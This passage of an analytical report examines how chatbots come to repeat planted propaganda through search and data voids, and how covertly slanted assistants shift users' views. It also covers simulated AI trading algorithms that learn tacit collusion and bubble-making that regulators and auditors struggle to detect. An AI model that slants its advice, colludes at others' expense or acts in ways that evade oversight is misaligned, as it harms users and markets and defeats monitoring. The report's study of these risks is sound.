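The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that the chatbots made the claim seem more authoritative by presenting it as an answer, and helped it reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. The first point is plausible, but there is no evidence for the second. The size of the audience depends on how many people asked a relevant question and what share of the answers repeated the false claim. If half did, 1,000 questions would have misled at most 500 people and a million questions at most 500,000, and NewsGuard's test is consistent with either number.

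Google and Microsoft could presumably estimate the number from their own records, but they have published no figure and did not respond to NewsGuard's requests for comment.

### Two ways to plant material

Someone who wants a chatbot to repeat a claim can try to get it into the model's training data, the text the model learns from. They can also publish the claim where the chatbot will find it when it searches the web, because the chatbot reads some of the search results and bases its answer on them.

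The Talarico claim almost certainly came from search. Developers collect training data well before they release a model, so that data could not have included anything about a video posted the day before.

A chatbot's claim is easier to trace when it comes from a web search than when it comes from training. With search, the chatbot often lists its sources, outsiders can open them, and the company can block a bad site within hours. But the listed sources can be irrelevant, as some of AI Overview's have been. A claim learned in training comes with no list of sources and may stay in the model until the company retrains or replaces it. An auditor can look for such claims by turning search off and asking again, but this won't show which training documents they came from.

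Suppose a propagandist publishes ten pages about an event, and a chatbot reads ten pages at random from all those available. If news organisations have published 500 articles about the event, the chatbot will read 0.2 of the propagandist's pages on average. If they have published only two, it will read more than eight. Search engines try to favour reliable sites rather than choosing at random, but they have few reliable articles to promote when news organisations have barely covered an event.

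Copyright disputes may widen these gaps. Many mainstream publishers block AI companies from collecting their articles (Drozdiak, 2026, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*), while propaganda sites have a strong incentive to allow it.

### The Pravda network and the data-void explanation

The pro-Kremlin Pravda network of copied articles is the best-known suspected attempt to plant material for AI to pick up. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network 33% of the time and that seven of them cited its articles, according to Daily Declaration's *Sobering Study Uncovers Russian Propaganda in AI Chatbots* (2025).

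NewsGuard had got a similar result the year before with stories created by John Mark Dougan, the American in Moscow behind the CopyCop sites. It entered 57 prompts into ten chatbots (Axios, *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda*, 2024), and 32% of the answers repeated his stories (Sadeghi, 2024).

Other researchers found a much lower rate in 2025 when they tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok with known false claims. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. The researchers found little evidence that Russia had successfully "groomed" the models by flooding the internet. They suggest instead that chatbots refer to such sites mainly when little else has been published on the question.

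More recent tests haven't settled the dispute. CASM Technology, a British research company, found that chatbots cited a propaganda group's falsehoods as legitimate in nearly 500 of 3,000 queries, or about 17%. According to Drozdiak, the company concluded that Russian actors had deliberately targeted chatbots in preference to traditional search. In October 2026 the Global Disinformation Index tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that about seven in ten of the relevant answers repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-directed or Kremlin-aligned sites.

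These rates range from 5% to about 70% largely because the researchers asked different questions. GDI chose subjects where it had shown that a data void existed, so its figure applies to the questions chatbots are most likely to get wrong. If one in 1,000 questions from ordinary users concerned such subjects, a 70% failure rate on them would affect only 0.07% of all answers. Nobody outside the AI companies knows the real proportion of such questions. GDI also suggests excluding known propaganda sites, and it has an interest in that conclusion because it has supplied lists of unreliable sites to the advertising industry.

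The two explanations partly overlap. In the example with ten planted pages, a propagandist can raise the pages' share either by publishing more of them or by choosing an event that journalists have ignored. But the explanations lead to different predictions about well-covered subjects. If flooding works by itself, chatbots should also repeat planted claims that hundreds of reliable articles contradict. The 5% result suggests that they seldom do.

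The intentions of the people behind the sites are harder to establish. A site with almost no human readers may be meant for machines, or it may have failed to find an audience. In the Talarico case, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, it isn't clear whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots or benefited from them by accident.

### Slanted assistants that users did not notice

A tool that keeps offering reasonable arguments for one side is much harder to notice than a planted falsehood, which can be checked. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) tested such a tool with 1,506 people, who each wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help, while the others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and that the researchers had secretly set up to favour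 one side.

People with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as those without one to write a post that took its side. Their stated opinions also moved towards its position, though by less, in a later survey that they answered without the assistant. This suggests that they had not simply accepted its suggestions to finish sooner. Most did not notice that the assistant was biased or that it had influenced them.

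Williams-Ceci and colleagues found the same pattern in two later experiments with 2,582 people, on subjects such as standardised testing and the death penalty. Most participants were again unaware of the bias. Warning them about it before or after they wrote did not reduce the effect. The arguments in the suggestions did not fully explain the shift. One possibility is that people came to believe what they had just written.

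The experiments show that asking users whether a tool is biased is an unreliable way to detect bias. They don't show how long the change in opinion lasts, because both teams measured opinions immediately after the task. The participants were also paid to write about an assigned subject, and someone who cares deeply about an issue might reject the suggestions.

### Chatbots that openly try to persuade

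In the largest experiments on political persuasion, participants knew they were talking to an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Science*, had 76,977 British adults talk with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the ratings of people a model had tried to persuade with the ratings of a control group.

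Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point on average, in line with the weak effect of profiling in the covert Reddit experiment. The researchers estimated that a model combining the most persuasive methods would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1 points.

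That model would also get nearly a third of its factual claims wrong. The methods that made models more persuasive generally made them less accurate. Auditors could look for these errors, but an operator who accepted a smaller persuasive effect could use only true facts that favour one side.

When the researchers contacted participants again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. A 10-point shift would have shrunk to about 4 points.

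In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people during real election campaigns to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. Before the 2024 US election, a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland in 2025, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points. The US effects were small, but larger than researchers usually find for campaign videos.

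A shift of 4 points on a 100-point scale does not mean that 4% of votes changed, because most of the people who moved would still have voted the same way. Participants had also agreed to take part and were paid to keep talking, while a voter outside the study can close the window. The later discussion of undetected exploitation covers whether such effects change election results.

Since participants knew they were talking to an AI, a label saying so would not have prevented these effects. The experiments do not show whether hidden persuasion works better than open persuasion. People might resist an open advocate more, or they might give less attention to an assistant that mentions politics only in passing.

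### Why the person affected cannot tell

Suppose people's answers to the same political question normally vary from month to month with a standard deviation of 15 points. Someone whom a chatbot has moved by 4 points cannot distinguish this from the effect of a change in mood or something they read in the news. But a study with 1,000 people in a treatment group and 1,000 in a control group could easily detect an average shift of that size. The standard error of the difference would be 15 × √(2/1,000), or about 0.7 points, and the shift would be about six times as large.

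Researchers can see the effect because they know what the chatbot was instructed to do, keep every conversation and have a comparison group. An ordinary user has one conversation and doesn't know what the chatbot would have told someone else. Two people who ask the same question can get different answers because of their wording, their location, earlier conversations or chance. The answers also disappear from view when the window closes, so journalists can't collect them later as they can old posts.

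### Test accounts, donated conversations and company records

NewsGuard's check on the Talarico claim was an audit, in which someone outside the company that runs the chatbot asked it a chosen question and recorded the answer. Auditors can repeat the question, vary one detail at a time and compare products, all without needing access to anyone's private conversations.

An audit can only cover the questions its designers think of. NewsGuard knew about the video, so it knew what to ask. Even with the right questions, an auditor who waited a week might have found corrected answers and concluded that nothing had gone wrong.

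Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. If a chatbot gives a slanted answer in one conversation in 1,000, chosen at random, an auditor who runs 300 test conversations has a 26% chance of seeing one, and needs about 3,000 to reach 95%. If the slant appears only for a particular group, such as undecided voters in one state, an auditor whose accounts don't resemble that group could run a million tests and find nothing. And if every statement in an answer is true, the auditor has to decide what a balanced answer would have contained, and there is no agreed standard for that.

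Researchers could instead ask volunteers to donate their chat histories. These would contain the questions people really asked, as well as long conversations and answers that depended on what the chatbot remembered about them. But a panel of volunteers has to be large to catch an uncommon event. If 1% of a chatbot's users had received a particular false claim, a representative panel of 2,000 would include about 20 of them. If only 0.01% had, the expected number would be 0.2.

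People who volunteer their chat histories for research would not be representative. Those who talk to a chatbot about their health, their marriage or an unpopular political view have good reason to keep the history private, and they may be the ones who trust the chatbot most. Some will have deleted their conversations. People who saw an AI summary above their search results may have no transcript to share.

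The companies' records could show what neither of these methods can. Google could count the answers that linked Talarico to the accusation between 20 and 22 October and publish the total without releasing any conversations. It could also report when the answers changed. Microsoft could do the same for Copilot.

Such a disclosure would depend on a company investigating its own product. If the company had introduced the slant itself, or had failed to enforce its election safeguards, it would have a reason to investigate narrowly or not at all. An independent auditor with access to the records could reduce this problem, but users would lose some privacy. The auditor would still have no records of conversations the company had deleted or never kept, or of conversations with open-weight models that people run themselves.

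Even complete records would show only what the chatbot told people, not whether it changed their minds.

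## Trading algorithms that learn to collude without communicating

Most of the earlier cases involved somebody who set out to deceive, but trading algorithms may be able to take money from other investors without anyone intending it. In simulated markets, separate algorithms have learned to compete less with each other, which raises their profits at other traders' expense. Nobody appears to have confirmed a case in a live financial market, and doing so would be hard.

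Traditional trading programs follow rules that people wrote. The algorithms discussed here use reinforcement learning: a program tries different actions, records how much each one earned and gradually favours those that paid best. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, note that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses this technique. It is unclear how much trading works this way. The Regulatory Review gives an estimate of over 60% for the share of US stock transactions carried out by accounts using AI, but this probably includes many programs with fixed rules.

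### How Q-learning works

Dou and colleagues used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The algorithm keeps a table with an entry, Q(s,a), for every situation s and every action a that it could take there. The entry estimates the total profit, now and later, from taking that action. After each trade, the algorithm updates one entry:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α)Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′)]

Here r is the profit the algorithm has just made, s′ is the situation that follows, and max Q(s′,a′) is the highest entry for that situation across all available actions a′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future profit counts compared with profit now. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the new experience gets compared with the old estimate.

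Suppose the entry for a small purchase is 100. The purchase earns 4, and the best entry in the next situation is 110. With γ = 0.95 and α = 0.1, the new experience is worth 4 + 0.95 × 110 = 108.5, so the entry becomes 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 108.5 = 100.85.

Most of that 108.5 comes from the situation the purchase led to. An algorithm can therefore learn that a profitable trade today leads to a worse situation tomorrow, without representing why.

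The algorithm must also try actions that look worse, or it would never correct its mistakes. Early in training it mostly acts at random, which researchers call exploration. Later it mostly takes the action with the highest entry, called exploitation.

### A simulated market with two informed traders

In the main experiment, two speculators each use their own Q-learning algorithm. In every round they trade a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire, and both know exactly what it will be worth.

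The market has three other kinds of participant. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, such as needing cash. "Information-insensitive" investors, such as pension funds hedging a risk or amateurs reading price charts, ignore news about the asset and buy more when its price is below the usual value. A market maker sets the price after seeing the combined order of the speculators and noise traders, but not who placed which part.

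The speculators cannot send messages or see each other's orders. Each algorithm chooses among 15 order sizes based on the last round's price, the last round's value and the current value. With 31 price levels and 10 possible values, its table has 31 × 10 × 10 × 15 = 46,500 entries.

Buying pushes the price up, so each speculator's order reduces the other's profit. Suppose the asset is worth $12 more than usual and every unit the speculators buy raises its price by $1.

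| What the speculators do | Units bought | Price rise | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 4 and 4 | $8.00 | $16.00 and $16.00 |
| Act as a cartel | 3 and 3 | $6.00 | $18.00 and $18.00 |
| One cheats on the cartel | 4.5 and 3 | $7.50 | $20.25 and $13.50 |

In the competitive case, each speculator chooses the order that earns it the most, given what the other is buying. In the cartel, they choose the orders that earn the most jointly. Dou and colleagues place their results between these two benchmarks with an index:

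Δ = (π − πN) / (πM − πN)

Here π is a speculator's average profit, πN is the competitive profit and πM is the cartel profit. The index is 0 under full competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. If each speculator in the example earned $17.50, the index would be (17.50 − 16) / (18 − 16) = 0.75.

### Punishment when noise is low

When noise traders placed only small orders, the algorithms reached an index of about 0.75. To find out how, the researchers forced one of them to trade more heavily for a single round. It gained and its rival lost, but in the next round both traded heavily and earned less than usual.

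Economists call this a price-trigger strategy. Both speculators limit their trading as long as the price stays near the level that mutual restraint would produce, and compete hard for a while if it moves too far. A surprise order from noise traders could set off the same response. A surprise order 0.25% of the size of a speculator's average order had no effect, but surprises of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all led to similarly heavy trading in the next round.

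Punishment works in the example because it can cost the cheat more than cheating gains. Cheating on the cartel gains $2.25 once, and each later round of full competition costs the cheat $2. With γ = 0.95, the present value of that loss is $1.90 for one round of punishment, which is too little to deter cheating, but about $3.70 for two. In the simulations, too, punishment generally lasted more than one round, although it was much weaker in the second.

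The algorithms learn to collude without reasoning about each other. While both act at random, heavy trading looks more profitable, so both start by trading heavily. They then learn that profits are low after a large price move. Heavy trading causes more of these moves, so its estimated value gradually falls below that of restraint. Once both hold back, restraint is profitable and its estimated value rises.

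The researchers confirmed the mechanism by removing the last price from the algorithms' memory. The index fell to zero.

### Over-learned caution when noise is high

When noise traders place very large orders, the last price reveals little about what the other speculator did. The algorithms then have no basis for punishing each other, and when the researchers forced one to trade heavily, the other did not react. The algorithms still made collusive profits. The index was high when noise was very low or very high, and lower in between.

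This happens because bad luck affects the algorithms for longer than good luck does. Suppose a heavy order earns 10 on average and a light one earns 9, but noise can raise or lower the heavy order's profit by 50. If we ignore future profits and set α = 0.1, one unlucky round changes the heavy order's entry to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−40) = 5. This is below 9, so the algorithm switches to light orders and rarely tries a heavy one again, which leaves the mistaken estimate in place. One lucky round would raise the entry to 15, but the algorithm would then keep placing heavy orders, and their results would bring the estimate back towards 10.

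Both algorithms make the same mistake, so both trade lightly, as members of a cartel would. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity", and they call the price-trigger kind collusion through "artificial intelligence".

It is debatable whether the first of these labels should include the word "collusion", since neither algorithm's restraint depends on the other's. Dou and colleagues' definition requires only that the speculators earn more than under competition and that either could gain for a while at the other's expense. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a study of collusion among different language models, cites earlier research showing that too little exploration can produce outcomes that merely seem collusive. Better learning reduces excessive caution, so the cause matters when choosing a remedy. When Dou and colleagues set α to the lowest value they tested,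 which makes an algorithm average over many more rounds, the index in the noisy market fell to between 0.1 and 0.2.

### What the other investors lose

In the low-noise market, each of the two speculators earned about 54 units per round on average, and the information-insensitive investors lost the combined 108. In the high-noise market, the speculators earned about the same, but 88 units came from those investors and 20 from noise traders.

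Collusion caused only a small part of this loss. The model's formulas imply that competing speculators would have earned about 49 each and members of a perfect cartel about 55 each. Collusion therefore raised the speculators' profits by about 10% and cost the other investors roughly 10 of the 108. They would have lost the rest anyway, because they were trading against speculators who knew the asset's value. An index of 0.75 can make the money at stake seem larger than it is.

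Collusion also makes prices less informative. In the $12 example, competition moves the price $8 towards the asset's true value. With an index of 0.75, each speculator buys 3.5 units instead of 4, so the price moves only $7. Dou and colleagues measure price informativeness as the variance of the speculators' orders divided by the variance of the noise traders' orders, and the smaller orders lower this ratio by about 23%. Collusion also reduces liquidity, which they measure by how little the market maker's own holdings have to change to absorb a noise trader's order.

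In the low-noise market, the index fell as the number of speculators rose from four to nine, while liquidity and informativeness improved. The high-noise results are harder to interpret because the paper reports that the index rose with more speculators, but calls this consistent with a theoretical result that predicts a fall.

### Planning algorithms that create bubbles

The algorithms in the first paper only react to what has just happened. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a second paper, in which the three economists gave speculators' algorithms a planning module that predicts how today's trades will affect later prices. The simulated market also contains trend followers, who buy because a price has been rising, and arbitrageurs, who bet against mispricing but have limited capital.

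When trend following was strong, the algorithms learned to buy heavily together, inflate the price and then sell together. They could do the same in reverse, driving the price too low.

Suppose good news raises the value of a share from $100 to $110. The speculators buy at an average of $105, and the rising price attracts trend followers, who push it to $120. The speculators sell to them at an average of $115, and the price then falls back to $110. The speculators make $10 a share. They would have made only $5 by selling at $110, and the other $5 is the trend followers' loss.

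This is harder to sustain than holding back. Once a bubble is large, each speculator wants to sell before the others do. If no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish a speculator who broke from the strategy. The algorithms overcame both problems with a more complex set of price triggers, again without communicating. Itay Goldstein suggests in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that regulators may find this more worrying than the first result, because the behaviour makes prices volatile and fragile as well as less competitive.

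### Why nobody may notice

Human cartels leave messages and records of meetings, and their members may confess. Algorithms that learn to collude leave no such evidence, because their owners have agreed to nothing and the code contains no instruction to cooperate. Buying less of an asset than one could is also lawful.

That leaves the price, but in a real market nobody observes what the competitive price would have been. Dou and colleagues could calculate it only because they had built the market. In the $12 example, an investigator would see two traders buying 3.5 units each, without knowing that competition would have led them to buy 4. Two traders who competed fully but thought the asset was worth only $10.50 more than usual would buy the same amount, so the investigator couldn't tell the two cases apart without knowing what the traders knew about the asset's value.

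Price-trigger punishment might show up as bursts of heavy trading after a price jump. But programs that are not colluding also trade more after a jump, and algorithms that merely trade too cautiously use no punishment, so there would be none to detect.

### What the law requires

American competition law generally requires an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits a "contract, combination... or conspiracy" that restrains trade, and courts do not treat rivals as conspirators just because they watch each other and behave alike. Goldstein explains that regulators look for communication or intent because they assume people would struggle to sustain collusion without them. That may be true of people, but the simulations suggest that algorithms can sustain collusion without either.

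Manipulation law has a similar gap. Section 9(a)(2) of the US Securities Exchange Act forbids a series of trades that raises or lowers a security's price "for the purpose of inducing" others to buy or sell it. The planning algorithms induce trend followers to buy, but a program has no purpose in the legal sense.

A firm that owns colluding algorithms might still be liable. If its staff saw an algorithm inflating prices in tests and used it anyway, a prosecutor could argue that they intended to inflate prices. This gives firms a reason not to examine their algorithms too closely.

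The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation depends less on intent, because it covers trades that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about a price. Algorithms that create bubbles might well break that rule, but the rule would be harder to apply to algorithms that only trade too little.

Prosecutors would have a more familiar case if competitors had all bought their software from one supplier. Lawyers call coordination through a shared supplier a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, and Dou and colleagues suggest that trading systems built on similar models could have the same effect. Investigators can obtain a supplier's contracts and customer lists, although buying the same product as a rival does not by itself prove an agreement.

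### What market surveillance records

The main American surveillance record, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), tracks trading across the country's stock and options markets, so regulators can follow activity spread over many exchanges. But a record of orders shows what an algorithm did, not what it had learned or how it would have responded to a different rival. Goldstein adds that researchers have no available data on which traders use which algorithms.

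The CAT's future is also uncertain. Its operating costs rose from an estimated $55.8 million in 2016 to a budget of more than $248 million in 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails*. A federal appeals court rejected its funding model that year, and the SEC has been reducing the system's cost since, as InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback* (2025) reports.

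In January 2026 the SEC allowed the CAT to stop collecting and keeping many personal details, including names and addresses. In March it approved the deletion of data more than three years old, according to Markets Media's *SEC Deletes CAT Data Older than Three Years* (2026). The same decision relaxed data-processing deadlines and capped spending, according to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026).

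On 20 November the SEC proposed repealing the rule that established the CAT, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that the SEC would take over the system from 29 exchanges and associations, and that Congress, rather than the industry, would fund it. Exchanges and brokers would still report substantially the same data. The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

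The three-year limit probably makes algorithmic collusion harder to find than the missing names do. An investigator can search for patterns without knowing who owns each account, though linking accounts to one owner would then take an extra step. But to show that learning algorithms changed a market, the investigator needs data from before firms adopted them. If firms did so in early 2023, that data could already be gone. Even a complete record would not guarantee detection, since the estimates in the next section suggest that regulators also miss manipulation by people.

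### Would it happen in a real market?

In slides discussing *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Hao Yang (2025) praised the experiments but asked whether traders train algorithms for so long in practice. He also pointed out that market conditions change and that firms may not have enough observations to train on.

During training, each algorithm tried each order size about 1.3 million times through random exploration alone, and the simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At one round per second during US trading hours, that would take from about 3.4 to 8,500 years. At one round per millisecond, it would take from less than a day to about 8.5 years.

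Firms can avoid the wait by training algorithms in a simulation. But the algorithms then learn to collude with simulated rivals, and real rivals may behave differently.

In reply to a related objection, Goldstein argues that experiments on people may mislead because people behave differently in a laboratory, whereas algorithms cannot detect that they are in one. That is true of Q-learning, but it does not show that the simulated market resembles a real one. Real speculators have different and imperfect information, and owners of trading software replace it when it performs badly.

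Collusion that depends on poor learning could end if firms replace their software. In the noisy market, an algorithm with the lowest α scored 1.2 on the index against a rival with the highest α, which means it earned more than its share of a perfect cartel's profit. Each firm therefore has a reason to upgrade. Dou and colleagues respond that both earn less if both upgrade, and that algorithms allowed to choose their own α settled on cruder learning. This is little reassurance to a real firm, because it cannot count on its rivals to keep using bad software. Collusion through punishment held up better when the two algorithms learned at different rates.

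Experiments with other trading algorithms give mixed results. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025) found that one learning market maker took business from another while narrowing the average gap between buying and selling prices, which benefits everyone else. But one algorithm's gain was the other's loss, so they had no joint profit to protect. By contrast, Thierry Foucault, a finance professor at HEC Paris, says in the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026) that the algorithms he and his colleagues tested typically stopped short of the most competitive prices. The researchers could easily describe the algorithms' behaviour but found it very difficult to predict or explain.

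The small number of traders is another limitation. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects*, research on algorithmic collusion deals almost entirely with firms that all run the same algorithm, and mostly with two firms. Both theory and experiments with people indicate that collusion is harder with more competitors. A widely traded American share has far more than nine informed traders, so collusion is more plausible in an obscure option with two or three.

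Language models weaken the objection about training time because they are already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that pairs of pricing agents based on GPT-4, a model now far out of date, reached above-competitive prices within a few hundred rounds. Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected how high prices rose. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites research by Affonso in which online platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that together exploited the biases of AI shopping assistants, without any agreement.

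Those agents were setting prices for goods, but evidence from simulated financial markets is less clear. In one simulation, Q-learning algorithms and language models acted as investors deciding whether to withdraw money from a fund. The Q-learning algorithms coordinated well, while the language models held more varied beliefs and coordinated less. Other simulations have produced conflicting results on whether language-model traders create bubbles or dampen them.

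If many firms use the same language model, their traders may also make the same mistakes. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that markets can cope with independent errors but may not cope with shared ones. On the same panel as Foucault, the investor Paul Kedrosky described a simulation in which AI traders with only about 6% of the market were enough to synchronize it. An outside observer could easily confuse this synchronization with collusion.

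Dou and colleagues also report that Gary Gensler, a former chair of the SEC, said high-frequency trading machines were already cooperating without human input. His remark is a reason to investigate, but it is not a documented case of such cooperation.

### Evidence from German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden, lasting changes in behaviour, such as a station starting to change its prices more often. In areas with two competing stations, profit margins rose where both seemed to have adopted the software, but not where only one had. Margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor.

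This pattern is hard to explain without weaker competition. If the software had simply cut costs or predicted demand better, a station with no competitor should have benefited too.

Because the researchers inferred adoption, they will have misclassified some stations, but errors of this kind usually make an effect look smaller rather than create a false one. Suppose 80% of the stations they identified as adopters really were, and errors at neighbouring stations were independent. Only 64% of the pairs they counted as double adopters would then be genuine. If margins rose by 10% in genuine pairs and not at all in the others, the measured rise would be 6.4%.

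A more serious concern is that stations choose when to adopt the software and may do so when they expect margins to change. The researchers tried to correct for this by using brand-level adoption decisions. They could not examine the software itself, so they could not tell whether it learned to punish price cuts as Dou and colleagues' algorithms did.

Petrol is also much easier to study than finance. German stations have to report their price changes to a public database, and wholesale prices give a good idea of their costs. But a speculator's margin depends on information that outsiders cannot observe.

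### Audits, simulated tests and rules about outcomes

Reading an algorithm's code would reveal little about whether it will collude. The Q-learning formula has no term for rivals, and the same code can learn to compete or to collude. An auditor would have to examine the trained system. The auditor could search a table of 46,500 entries for signs of punishment, but a large neural network has no such table.

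A better audit would change something and observe the result, as Dou and colleagues did when they removed past prices from the algorithms' memory. Regulators could also make one algorithm in a simulated market undercut the others and see whether they punish it. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) reviews experiments of this kind. In one experiment on electricity markets, some market designs led to temporary punitive bidding followed by recovery.

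Such a test would miss over-learned caution, which involves no punishment. It would also have to cover combinations of algorithms, because an algorithm that competes with most rivals may collude with a particular one. With twenty firms, there would be 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three to test, and the results could change whenever a firm updated its software.

Another option is to change what the law prohibits. Dou and colleagues cite the economist Joseph Harrington, who has considered defining collusion as keeping prices high through reward and punishment, with or without an agreement. Investigators would no longer need messages as evidence, but they would have to prove that the punishment took place. A rule based on profits alone would be worse. In the simulated market, colluding speculators earned 54, while competing ones would have earned about 49. Slightly better information could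 produce the same difference, and punishing firms for high profits would discourage the research that makes prices accurate.

Changing the market's design could reduce collusion without anyone having to prove guilt. Attracting more competitors should weaken collusion sustained by the threat of punishment. Making prices harder to interpret would weaken it too, but the simulations suggest that adding a lot of noise would bring collusion back by making the algorithms too cautious.

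Legal scholar Tom Lin, whose work The Regulatory Review summarises, proposes heavier penalties for financial misconduct involving AI and leniency for firms that tried to prevent it. This would give firms a reason to test their algorithms rather than avoid finding out what they do. Critics say that making policy through individual prosecutions leaves firms unsure of the rules, and Lin accepts that regulators would need to publish clear guidance.

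A more modest step would be to require every order to carry a code identifying the algorithm behind it, as the EU already requires in transaction reports, and to make firms keep a copy of each version. If regulators kept the records long enough, researchers could then compare trading before and after an algorithm's arrival without guessing who had adopted it.

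## How much goes undetected: estimates and the sceptics' case

Nobody appears to have caught trading algorithms colluding in a live market, but that alone doesn't show whether such collusion is absent or undetected. People who count fish, corporate frauds or fake accounts face the same problem. They have several ways to estimate how many cases a search misses, but each relies on an assumption about the undetected cases.

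### Buying fakes and counting how many survive

NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Latvia, buys fake engagement from commercial sellers and checks how much of it the platforms remove. The researchers know which accounts are fake because they paid for them, a ground truth that most studies lack.

*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports the latest round, in which the researchers bought engagement for 126 posts on seven platforms between September and November 2025. About 30,000 fake accounts delivered roughly 99,000 comments, likes, shares and views. The researchers checked the engagement after four weeks and the accounts after five.

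| Platform | Fake accounts removed | Fake engagement still online |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% (the study gives both) |

The seven platforms' removal rates for accounts averaged 50.4%, up from 13% in 2024. This average is not the share of all 30,000 accounts that were removed. Without the Russian network VKontakte, it would be 43%. Removing an account also doesn't always remove its engagement. VKontakte deleted nearly all of the fake accounts but left most of their engagement in place.

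Researchers can use a removal rate like this to estimate the total number of fake accounts. Suppose a platform removes 39% of the planted accounts, as Facebook did, and removes a million fakes of all kinds over the same period. If the planted accounts were as likely to be removed as other fakes, the platform had about 2.6 million fakes, of which 1.6 million remain.

The fake accounts the researchers bought probably weren't typical, because they were cheap ones that sellers rent to many customers, and the researchers used them only on non-political posts. Cyabra, a company that contributed to the study, found that newer fake accounts use AI to write comments that fit into real people's conversations, whereas older ones mostly boosted each other. A platform that catches half of the cheap accounts may catch far fewer of the newer ones.

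Removal is also an imperfect measure of detection, because a platform can recognise a fake account and leave it up. When the researchers gave TikTok a sample of their posts, it removed the fake activity on those posts but not on the others. TikTok could evidently confirm the fakes once alerted, but its routine checks had either missed them or not acted on them.

Most of what platforms miss may be unrelated to politics. NATO StratCom COE's *How social media companies are failing to combat inauthentic behaviour online* judged in the centre's first round that customers bought more than 90% of fake engagement for commercial purposes.

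### Comparing two independent searches

Suppose two teams search separately for influence operations in the same year. One finds 40 and the other 30, with 12 on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it is equally good at finding operations the first team missed, its 30 finds are 30% of the total, so the total is 30 / 0.3 = 100. Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58, which leaves 42 that neither has found. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of the next catch is marked.

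The overlap is small, so chance affects the estimate a lot. The same two teams could easily have had 8 or 16 operations in common, which would have given estimated totals of 150 or 75.

Shared blind spots are a bigger problem, because they always push the estimate down. Suppose there are 200 operations, 80 careless and 120 careful, and each team finds half of the careless ones and 5% of the careful ones. Each team's list would have 46 operations on average, and about 20 would be on both lists, nearly all of them careless. The formula would give a total of about 104, roughly half the true number.

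Shared tips have a similar effect. Anthropic found one of its 2026 cases through a tip from OpenAI, so counting it as two independent discoveries would make both companies' searches look more thorough than they are. Dividing up the work has the opposite effect. If one team covers Russian operations and the other Chinese ones, their lists will hardly overlap and the formula will give a total that is far too high.

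AI companies could try this method on their own cases, but they would have to exchange full lists, including unpublished cases. They would also have to recognise when two names refer to the same operator, as OpenAI did when it matched Anthropic's "influence as a service" business to an actor it had already banned.

### A scandal that exposed hidden fraud

In late 2001 an accounting scandal brought down Enron, an American energy company, and then its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Andersen's clients, about a fifth of large listed American companies, had to find new auditors, while journalists and short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) searched among them for similar frauds. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses this sudden scrutiny to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden.

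They compared the frauds that came to light at former Andersen clients with those at other companies. They counted only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001, so the new scrutiny could not have deterred them.

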